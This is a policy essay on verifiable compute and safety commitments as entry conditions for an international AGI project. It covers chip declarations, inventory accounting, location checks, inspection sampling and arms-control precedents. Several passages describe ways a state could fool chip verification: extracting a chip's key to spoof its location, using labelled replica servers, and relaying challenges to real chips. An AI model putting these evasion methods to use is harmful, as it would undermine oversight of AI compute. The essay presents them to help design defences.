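# Verifiable safety and compute commitments as entry conditions for an AGI project

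## What would an AGI project ask of a state that wants to join?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Several writers on AI policy have proposed that a group of governments jointly sponsor and oversee a single project to build it, and admit other states that accept certain limits. No such project exists. Governments have so far agreed on much looser forms of cooperation. The United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative in October 2026 to speed up scientific discovery with advanced AI and widen researchers' access to computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026).

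Entry conditions for an AGI project exist only as proposals. The most concrete set is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a plain-English draft treaty attached. Its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong and offers them to give others something definite to criticise. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Nine founding members would set up the project and write its rules: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Any other state could buy a stake and become a non-founding member, or stay outside "in good standing", a lower tier with fewer duties and privileges.

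### Why founders would set conditions

The founders' first interest is time. Once AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, progress could speed up sharply. Forethought wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI so that it can slow down, or stop for a few months, while that happens. A close rival could overtake the project during such a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, says he thinks the speed-up began around the summer of 2026. He proposes slowing down in steps, the last of which is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, and considers verifying compliance one of the serious challenges of that step.

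The founders would also care about other states' spying and about security wherever the project's models are kept, because a rival that has stopped training can still catch up by theft. They would care about safety rules abroad too. Haydn Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, worries about the "compute haven", a state that attracts AI developers with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) argues that countries with strict rules would not tolerate a competitor that undercuts both their safety and their industry.

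Threats alone probably would not prevent cheating. Forethought wants outsiders, especially those able to steal models or cut corners, to gain from the arrangement so that they have something to lose by cheating. In return, states that want to join would have to meet the entry conditions.

### What the rules would measure

Developers usually make a large AI model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Running the model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. The same advanced chips can be used for both training and inference, so a building full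 of them does not by itself show which one its owner is doing.

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2×10^25, according to Belfield, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. Chip speed is measured in operations per second, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that a treaty could limit either total operations or operations per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts 16 H100s at 15,824 trillion operations per second, or 989 trillion each. At that rate, one H100 would need about 32,000 years to perform 10^27 operations. A hundred thousand of them would need about four months, and longer in practice,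 since training does not keep chips at their peak speed. Applying a rule about training therefore depends in large part on knowing how many chips a state has.

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act already imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Forethought's draft uses 10^27. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a far stricter regime, would set its strict threshold a little below the roughly 4×10^24 FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which is at least 250 times lower than Forethought's. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that it would be better to limit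 what a model can do, but nobody knows that until after training, so thethresholds use FLOP as a proxy. A threshold of 10^27 may be a poor proxy, since Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26.

The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. For AI, that includes attesting to the size of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied and the amount of computing power in use. The verifier should be able to do this without exposing the developer's secrets.

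### The limit on training

Under Forethought's draft treaty, a member state may train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval. It must also accept oversight to verify that the training does not give the model the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". The project could move the threshold as algorithms improve. Members also contribute money, goods or services and accept the project's other agreements.

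The focus on automated research is deliberate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes an argument for restricting only the most dangerous capabilities and encouraging useful ones such as forecasting, though it acknowledges that developers may not be able to separate the two. To verify a member's compliance, inspectors would have to establish both how large a training run was and what the model learned from it, which a count of operations doesn't show.

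The proposal is also inconsistent about frontier training runs (the training of models at or near the highest capability of their time) outside the project. In the body of the note, members ban all such runs, but the treaty text allows members to carry them out with permission. Permits seem considerably harder to enforce than a ban, because an inspector has to tell an approved run from an unapproved one, possibly on the same machines, while under a ban any very large run outside the project is a violation.

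The test for non-members seems simpler. To be in good standing, a country must "verifiably" not have tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission, and must not have engaged in cyberattacks or other aggression against members. The word "tried" makes the first condition broad, since it includes runs that failed or that the state abandoned. But the condition covers only past conduct, so a country with a clean record could still have the chips, staff and code to begin a run next week. The body of the note also calls for a promise to stop frontier training, which would need different evidence from a record of past conduct.

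Meeting the conditions would not guarantee admission. Under the draft, a two-thirds majority of votes decides whether a non-member is in good standing and whether to exclude a would-be member that is willing to invest and obey the rules. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could block either decision but could not carry it alone. Besides meeting the technical conditions, an applicant would be trying to convince governments that have their own interests.

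### Chips, safety rules and security

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties may not export nuclear material to states that lack approved safeguards. Parties to the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had not been found compliant with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A state that fell short could correct its policies and ask for a new assessment.

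To be found compliant, a state would have to bring its domestic rules into line with the agency's safeguards and keep track of its chips. On the domestic side, Belfield has in mind rules that make developers notify the government and assess the risks before a frontier run, protect the model from theft, submit their data centres to audit and share safety-test results. The tracking would develop in stages:

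- Each advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry.
- Suppliers keep a chain of custody, a paper trail of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check it at random.
- Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to confirm a chip's location remotely.
- The parties withhold chips from states that stay outside the agency.

Belfield also proposes a separate frontier AI project led by the United States and its allies, and suggests that taking part in the Secure Chips Agreement "might be a condition" for joining it. The suggestion is made only in passing, but it implies a sequence in which a state submits to safeguards, gains access to chips, and then becomes eligible for the project. The last step would not be open to every state, since Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. Forethought, by contrast, would invite China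 as a non-founding member.

The leverage exists because many steps in the chip supply chain depend, by Belfield's account, on a single company, and because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile easily. Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, cheaper training methods and home-grown chip industries, and that critics could call it as unequal as the nuclear treaty. The home-grown industries seem the most serious of these problems. O'Keefe (2024), who proposes a similar plan in *Chips for Peace*, accepts that a successful independent chip industry in China would seriously weaken the scheme unless China were part of it.

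Chips for Peace proposes that member states commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and stopping non-members from undermining either effort. Membership would be open to most states willing to accept all three commitments. Members would write common safety standards into their own law, and anyone holding frontier models would have to meet security standards. To verify compliance, experts from a central body would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and powerful states would use their own intelligence services. A state that failed to comply would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

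O'Keefe thinks this works best where private companies do most of the frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government with its own frontier programme would be regulating itself. This limitation matters here because states with their own programmes are the applicants whose restraint the founders would most want to secure.

### What entrants would receive

In Forethought's scheme, states in good standing could trade in AI-related products and buy restricted access to the project's models through an interface that never exposes the weights. Together they would share 10% of the project's equity, half of it divided equally by country and half by population. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these states' sovereignty. A full member would also get a vote, the right to buy frontier chips, and profits in proportion to its investment. Only founding members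 would hold parts of the encrypted weights. If security allowed, Belfield would let the allied project transfer weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country. O'Keefe suggests subsidised model access, dedicated capacity for running models, or cash, and warns against benefits that a state could keep after breaking the agreement, such as chips and weights. The project could cut off model access as soon as it found a breach, but it could not recall weights that someone had already copied.

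### The missing method

*How to Catch a GPU* divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical mechanisms to verify and enforce compliance. Forethought's draft covers the first two in some detail, but its only mention of verifying an outside state's restraint is the word "verifiably". The draft does not require the state to declare its chips, give inspectors a right of entry, or name a technical test. It also leaves open how strong the evidence must be and who loses when it is unclear.

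The full footnotes in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* do not fill this gap. They cover matters such as the project's name, Taiwan's position and the Airbus precedent. Two describe technical safeguards. One is a cryptographic method for splitting the weights among founders, and the other is an arrangement that would let each founder destroy its own share of the chips if others broke the terms. These safeguards protect the founders from one another, and above all from the United States, but do not help anyone find out what an outsider is doing in its own data centres.

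O'Keefe says that nobody knows whether monitoring and verification can work at an acceptable cost. Ansari, who assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, concludes that international proposals, including Belfield's, depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Existing law offers little to borrow. Ansari finds that the European, American and British approaches all relied on computing figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check.

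The draft's rule that only members may buy frontier chips would make it hard for a non-member that depends on imports to reach 10^27 FLOP, whatever its intentions. But it would do little to stop a state that already has a large stock of chips, makes its own or rents them abroad.

The table restates the commitments as claims that a state would have to prove. Most come from the three proposals, but placing chips in custody is an extension of them. The closest idea is Belfield's "multiparty control", in which chips would start a frontier run only after every party had approved it cryptographically.

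| Commitment | What the state would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Declare its AI chips | The list is complete and gives each chip's true site, owner and use; the state has no hidden compute |
| Stay within the training limit | It has neither carried out nor attempted a run above the threshold without permission |
| Close its frontier programme | The work has stopped, and the state could not restart it quickly or in secret |
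| Place chips in custody | The chips are genuine, make up a meaningful share of its stock, and are beyond its unilateral use |
| Adopt safety rules | The rules protect as well as the project's own, and the state enforces them, including on its own agencies |
| Secure model weights | Attackers up to an agreed level of skill could not copy weights in its care |
| Refrain from aggression | It has not carried out cyberattacks or other hostile acts against members |

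## How much proof is enough to grant a privilege?

A state could not prove most of these claims beyond doubt. Nuclear safeguards have the same limitation. In these inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It aims for "credible assurances" and accepts that it cannot give absolute ones. The founding members of an AGI project would also have to accept some doubt, and decide how much for each privilege.

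### Correct and complete

A compute declaration is a state's formal account of its AI chips, including their sites, owners and uses. It is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a state declares 50,000 chips at four sites, and inspectors find exactly those chips there. They have confirmed that the declaration is correct but learned almost nothing about whether the state has a fifth site.

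The IAEA used to concentrate on nuclear material at declared facilities. After the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states, it began a programme in 1993 to check whether states had declared everything they should. That work led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It is still hard to establish that a declaration is complete. In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material.

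At declared sites, inspectors measure material, check building layouts and conduct surveillance. To find secret sites, they depend on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and their own limited information, then investigate places that look suspicious (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023).

The IAEA also looks for forbidden activity at declared sites. By analogy, a state could break an AI training limit in three ways: by removing chips from a declared site, carrying out an unapproved run on declared chips, or using hidden compute (chips it never declared).

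### How much, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which it cannot exclude the possibility of a bomb: 8 kg for plutonium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These amounts aren't physical minimums. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, as Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, and if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The threshold is partly a budget decision, because the agency is chronically short of money.

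Each quantity has a deadline for detection. An older edition of the IAEA glossary defines detection time as the longest time that may pass between the diversion of material and its detection. The agency bases this on how long a state would need to make the material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming everything else is ready. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. A yearly inspection could reveal that plutonium metal was missing, but probably too late to prevent a bomb.

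For AI chips, the quantity and the deadline depend on each other. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^27 operations in about four months, while 10,000 would need more than three years. Inspectors who came once a year could perhaps tolerate some doubt about 10,000 chips, but not about 100,000. The figures would also need regular revision. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI agreements, Daley (2026) points out that more efficient algorithms could let a run below the limit produce what the limit was meant to prevent.

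Late detection is a particular problem with AI because model weights are easy to copy. If inspectors discover a prohibited run only after someone has copied the finished model, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". Ansari judges that physical inspection of data centres is feasible now but cannot provide continuous monitoring. Daley therefore wants evidence from the chips while training is under way, and a quick procedure for challenging a suspected violator. That procedure would achieve little if nobody used it. The Chemical Weapons Convention authorises challenge inspections, but no party has ever carried one out, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

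### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 100 states apply and 20 of them cheat. Inspectors catch 70% of cheaters and never accuse an honest state, so they expose 14 cheaters, and the other six pass along with the 80 honest states. About 7% of the 86 states that pass are cheaters. If the inspectors caught only 30% of cheaters, 14 would pass, and cheaters would make up about 15% of the states that pass.

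This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let p be the share of applicants that would cheat and d the chance of catching a cheater. With no false alarms, the chance that a state with a clean result is cheating is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Share that would cheat | Left after 30% detection | Left after 70% detection | Left after 95% detection |
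|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 23% | 5% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern would hold for real ones. A founder that starts out suspicious will remain so after a fairly good inspection, so two governments could read the same clean report and reasonably vote differently.

If false alarms led inspectors to accuse one honest state in ten, the risk remaining after a clean result would rise only to about 8%, but eight of the 22 accused states would be innocent. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even if it complies.

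The share of cheaters is not fixed either, because inspections may deter some states. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and would aim to make cheating so easy to detect, and its consequences so serious, that complying is the rational choice. A 70% check might then leave less than 7%. Nobody can say how much less, and the IAEA describes deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify.

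Repeating an inspection helps only if the second visit can catch what the first one missed. If each visit had an independent 70% chance of exposing a cheater, a second visit would cut the remaining risk from 7% to about 2%. But if the six cheaters passed because they kept their chips in undeclared buildings, and inspectors visit only declared ones, more visits would leave the risk at 7%. A chip maker's sales records might help more than further visits, because they could reveal chips that no declared site contains.

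For years after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman report that these came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect after a family dispute. The discovery also made later clean results less convincing. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, mostly by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. They knew Iraq was good at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them. In fact Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996. When d is close to zero, a clean result barely reduces suspicion.

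### Privileges that founders can take back

Whether 7% is low enough depends on what the state would receive. Admitting all 86 states with clean results makes sense if the 80 honest ones do more good than the six cheaters do harm. That holds as long as the harm from one cheater is less than about 13 times the benefit from one honest member. With 30% detection, the limit falls to a little under six times.

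Access to the project's models through an interface could meet that standard, because the founders could withdraw it. They could not recall model weights, so they would want the remaining risk to be far lower before handing any over. The table suggests this would be hard to achieve. If one applicant in five cheats, inspectors would have to catch about 96% of cheaters to bring the risk down to 1%.

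The ability to withdraw a privilege also gives a state a reason to comply. In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, one state offers another concessions in return for not arming, and takes them back if it detects cheating. The more the second state stands to lose, the less closely the first has to watch it. A member that already holds the weights has less to lose, so the founders would need to monitor it more closely.

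Privileges that founders can withdraw still need continuing checks, and somebody has to act on the results. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a two-thirds vote decides whether a member is in good standing, which could be slow if the evidence were ambiguous. The IAEA relaxes some inspections for a state once it has concluded that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. An AGI project could reward a good record in the same way, though a state might behave well just to reach the tier that holds the model weights.

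### Why states refuse access

The simplest way to catch more cheaters is to let inspectors go everywhere. Coe and Vaynman, who are political scientists, argue that states seldom accept this because the access that proves compliance also exposes secrets. In their model a deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** the chance of detection must be high enough to deter cheating. The minimum rises with how quickly a state could cheat successfully and how much it would gain.
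- **Security:** inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by building up its own arms, than keep to the deal. The maximum tends to be lower where other secrets lie close to the thing under inspection.

A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if the minimum monitoring needed to verify compliance is no higher than the maximum that states will accept. If inspections revealed only whether states were complying, states could always find an adequate level of monitoring, and it would never have to be perfect.

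The Iraqi office that had hidden the country's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors had to visit the palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq's obstruction of visits to such places could therefore have been meant to protect him, but senior American officials took it as a sign of guilt. Founding members should be careful about how they interpret an applicant's refusal to open a military data centre.

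The dispute over a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s centered on the same fear. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) put the American request at eight to ten inspections a year, down from between twelve and twenty. By April 1963 the Western governments were asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three, as the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963) records.

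Khrushchev often argued that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The American ambassador in Moscow had reported the previous summer that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles" (State Department, *Editorial Note*). In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of three. The treaty that followed banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

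Three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley observes that neither number came from a seismologist. Some scholars think domestic politics was the main obstacle to arms control in this period. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home had so much influence because neither side would accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. The test-ban talks seem to fit both explanations. The two sides also disagreed about how to carry out the inspections, so a compromise on five might not have been enough to reach agreement.

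### Better analysis and narrower questions

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that new technology for learning about other states from a distance does not always make agreement easier. Daley extends the argument to AI, using the example of an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. Software that can spot a prohibited run in the monitoring data can also draw other conclusions from it. Regular reports of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. An inspected state also has to worry about what better software could extract from the same records in a few years.

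Daley expects these effects to reinforce one another. Fear of spying leads a state to hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Daley argues from history and reasoning, not measurements, so it's hard to know how strong the cycle would be. Applicants to an AGI project might also tolerate more exposure than rivals would, because they would receive privileges in return.

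One reply is managed access, in which inspectors see what they need to answer an agreed question and the host shields everything else. Kennedy offered the Soviet Union a simple version that let the Soviets take security precautions while moving the inspectors, provided the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place and were free to inspect a limited area.

In negotiations over the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed monitoring a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

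A comparable question for AI would be whether any run on a set of declared chips had exceeded 10^27 operations. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims of this kind, and note that the methods for checking them vary in maturity. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a claim is true without revealing anything else, could answer this question. But *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that for some computations there are limits to how quickly anyone can check the result, even when nothing has to be kept private. Daley adds that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. This is encouraging, but those tasks are a long way from a whole inspection system facing a hostile state.

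A neutral inspectorate could also keep the raw data to itself and report only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep spies out. Spying is a realistic worry, since the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

Narrow questions can also leave violations undetected. American negotiators knew the Soviet Union could hide some missile violations under the limited inspections. The later nuclear deal with Iran provided thorough monitoring of civilian plants but, by Coe and Vaynman's account, no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. If an AGI project exempted military data centres for similar reasons, it would have to lower its estimate of d for any state that had them.

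## Can a state prove how many AI chips it has and where they are?

Inspectors cannot check how a state uses its chips until they know which chips it has, so a compute declaration is the natural first step for most applicants. No treaty requires one. The closest existing rule is in American export law, under which data centres specially authorised to receive advanced chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes this rule and assesses ten ways of checking where exported chips are, who has them and how they are used. Avellar and Grunewald focus on smuggling, but they suggest that the same methods could help monitor international agreements on AI.

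### What the declaration would contain

A useful declaration would have at least six kinds of entry.

| Entry | What it tells the project | What inspectors can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chip types | How much computing power the total represents | Makers' specifications |
| Serial numbers | Which individual chips the state claims to hold | Makers' and sellers' records, and the machines themselves |
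| Sites | Where to inspect | Visits and remote location checks |
| Owners | Who can move or sell the chips | Contracts and company registers |
| Power capacity | How many chips each site could run | Grid connections and electricity bills |
| Planned purchases | How the stock should change before the next declaration | Orders and export licences |

The chip types matter because the total number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Nvidia's older A100 runs at about a third of the H100's speed, so 30,000 A100s are equivalent to roughly 9,500 H100s. 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s would be equivalent to nearly 70,000 H100s.

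Power capacity is a rough check on the number of chips a state declares. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling. A 50-megawatt site could therefore run about 35,000 of them, and a state that listed only 10,000 there would have to explain what the remaining power was for.

The declaration would also have to include fairly small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers may be able to spread one training run across many data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart would track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret buildings.

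### Balancing the account

Inspectors can test a declaration much as an auditor tests a company's stock:

closing stock = opening stock + purchases + domestic production − exports − losses − retirements

Suppose a state starts the year with 50,000 chips, buys 20,000, makes none, exports 2,000 and writes off 300. It should end the year with 67,700. If inspectors find 66,500, the state has 1,200 chips to account for.

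Nuclear inspectors keep a similar account, but they often have to measure powders and liquids, so small discrepancies are normal. Chips can be counted individually, so an honest state's account should balance almost exactly.

A dishonest state might claim that missing chips had broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, the state in the example would lose between 200 and 300 chips. The study covers one well-run centre and only a few failures, so inspectors couldn't treat 0.45% as a firm limit. But if the state reported 3,000 failures, they could reasonably ask to see the failed chips.

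The opening stock is harder to test. If the state leaves 20,000 chips off its first declaration and all later ones, the account will balance every year, and only outside evidence would expose the omission.

### Following chips from the factory

A chip registry like the one Belfield proposes would supply some of the evidence for how many chips a state has and where they are. Someone other than the applicant state would keep the registry and record each chip's owner and approved site. Each sale or move would require an update.

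Auditors could test the registry by picking chips at random and tracing the paperwork for each one from the manufacturer to the data centre. They would check whether the quantities, dates and parties agree across contracts, shipping documents, warehouse logs and the receiving site's records. Timber and other commodities certified as sustainable already go through similar checks.

The chip supply chain is concentrated, which gives Belfield's agreement its leverage and also makes a registry more practical. Many steps have only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled sensitive nuclear good has between six and 59 makers. A registry that began at the factory could record nearly every new chip with the cooperation of very few firms.

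Many more companies handle the chips further down the chain. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think it is impractical to follow every chip through this network, partly because the US government cannot easily inspect a foreign reseller's books. They consider document checks a weak safeguard on their own, since companies can forge papers and hide behind shell companies.

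An applicant state could reduce this difficulty by requiring its own companies to open their records, but it could not require this of resellers in other countries, some of which might have no interest in joining the project.

### Timing a chip's reply

Paperwork shows where a chip should be. Delay-based location verification tests where it is by measuring how long it takes to answer a message:

1. A landmark server, whose location the inspectors know, sends the chip a random number.
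2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
4. The server converts the time the exchange took into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 1 ms after the server sends its request, the signal has travelled at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is within 100 km of the server. It is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment adds delays. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further.

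A chip's reply time can securely establish only an upper limit on its distance, because an operator can delay a reply but cannot send a signal faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private lines could still make a distant chip seem near. This works if the inspectors have calibrated their system to the ordinary internet, which is much slower than the physical limit. Radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, faster than light in fibre, so a strict inspector would conclude from a 1 ms round trip only that the chip is within 150 km.

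A state could also attack the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the chip's secret key the main security problem. Whoever extracts the key can put it in a cheap device near the landmark server, and that device can then impersonate a chip hundreds of kilometres away. A state has its chips in its own buildings and can afford a good laboratory, so this threat is more serious for an AGI project than for a company worried about smugglers. The project would also need to protect the landmark servers, since anyone who controlled one could falsify the measurements.

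Even with honest replies, the method is imprecise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to show export officials whether a chip has left the country. But an AGI project would want to know whether the chip was still in the declared building, and a state could move it to a secret site across town without changing the reading much.

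The chip also has to be running and connected to a network, so the method cannot track it through shipping or storage. A military data centre might refuse any outside connection. The method is attractive because of its low cost: Avellar and Grunewald give estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers.

### How many chips to check

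Inspectors visiting in person could check a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, each random check has a 99% chance of finding the chip present. The chance that 300 checks all find the chip present is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. More generally, if a share f is missing and the inspectors make n checks, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

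| Share of declared chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the total stock makes almost no difference to these figures, but it does affect which row inspectors should use. One percent of a stock of 50,000 chips is 500, while one percent of two million is 20,000. At peak speed, 20,000 H100s could perform 10^27 operations in about 19 months. Inspectors would need about 600 checks to have a 95% chance of noticing that 10,000 of the two million chips were missing.

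The arithmetic assumes that the inspectors choose chips from the whole list. Suppose a state has 20 sites and all the missing chips belong to one of them. Inspectors who visit five sites have at most a 25% chance of discovering that chips are missing, however many they examine at each site. They must also choose after the state has fixed its list, and arrive before it can move chips between sites.

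To avoid most of the travel, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials pick chips at random by serial number and require the owner to send them to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The owner could use spare chips in the meantime. This might help an applicant state with military data centres, because the chips could be tested without inspectors entering the site. The check would show that the state still had the chips and could deliver them quickly, but not which building they had come from.

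### The Super Micro case

The sampling figures also hold only if every check gives the right answer. If inspectors recognise a fake only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding a 1% gap, rather than 95%, and if they never recognise one, more checks don't help.

A criminal case in New York shows how inspectors could be deceived about where chips are. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved setting out non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers attached. During an inspection,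 one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Much of the story has not yet been tested in court. The trial is now due in March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

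Still, the alleged method is simple, and a government would find it easier than a contractor because it could print the labels, choose the guides and decide who entered the building. Inspectors who only read serial numbers would be checking the labels without verifying the hardware.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors look for signs of tampering with labels, confirm that the equipment works and check the identity of the people showing them round. Inspectors would first screen chips by serial number, then switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with its secret key. They should probably disconnect the machine from outside networks during this test. Otherwise, a dummy server could forward the request to the real chip in another country and pass back its response.

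### How the methods compare

Avellar and Grunewald rate each of their ten methods on how established it is, how well it would detect violations and how much access it needs. They chose methods that governments could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the chips are** | | | |
| Export document checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
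| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location checks | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| **Who has them** | | | |
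| Stricter checks on customers' identity | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those identity checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| **What they are for** | | | |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing power sold by cloud companies | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgement, not the result of tests. A "high" rating means that smuggling brokers, companies using intermediaries and well-resourced groups linked to a state would find the method difficult to evade. An applicant state that decided to cheat would be a tougher opponent than any of these, because it would control the buildings, the customs service and the police. The high rating for delay-based checks looks generous against such a state, given what it could do to extract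 a key. But an applicant wants the inspectors' approval and could allow visits that a private chip owner would resist.

Inspecting a site by video is cheaper than visiting it but easier to fake, particularly now that AI can generate convincing live video. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the auditor give unpredictable instructions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code. Each fixed camera would have its own cryptographic identity and be in view of another camera.

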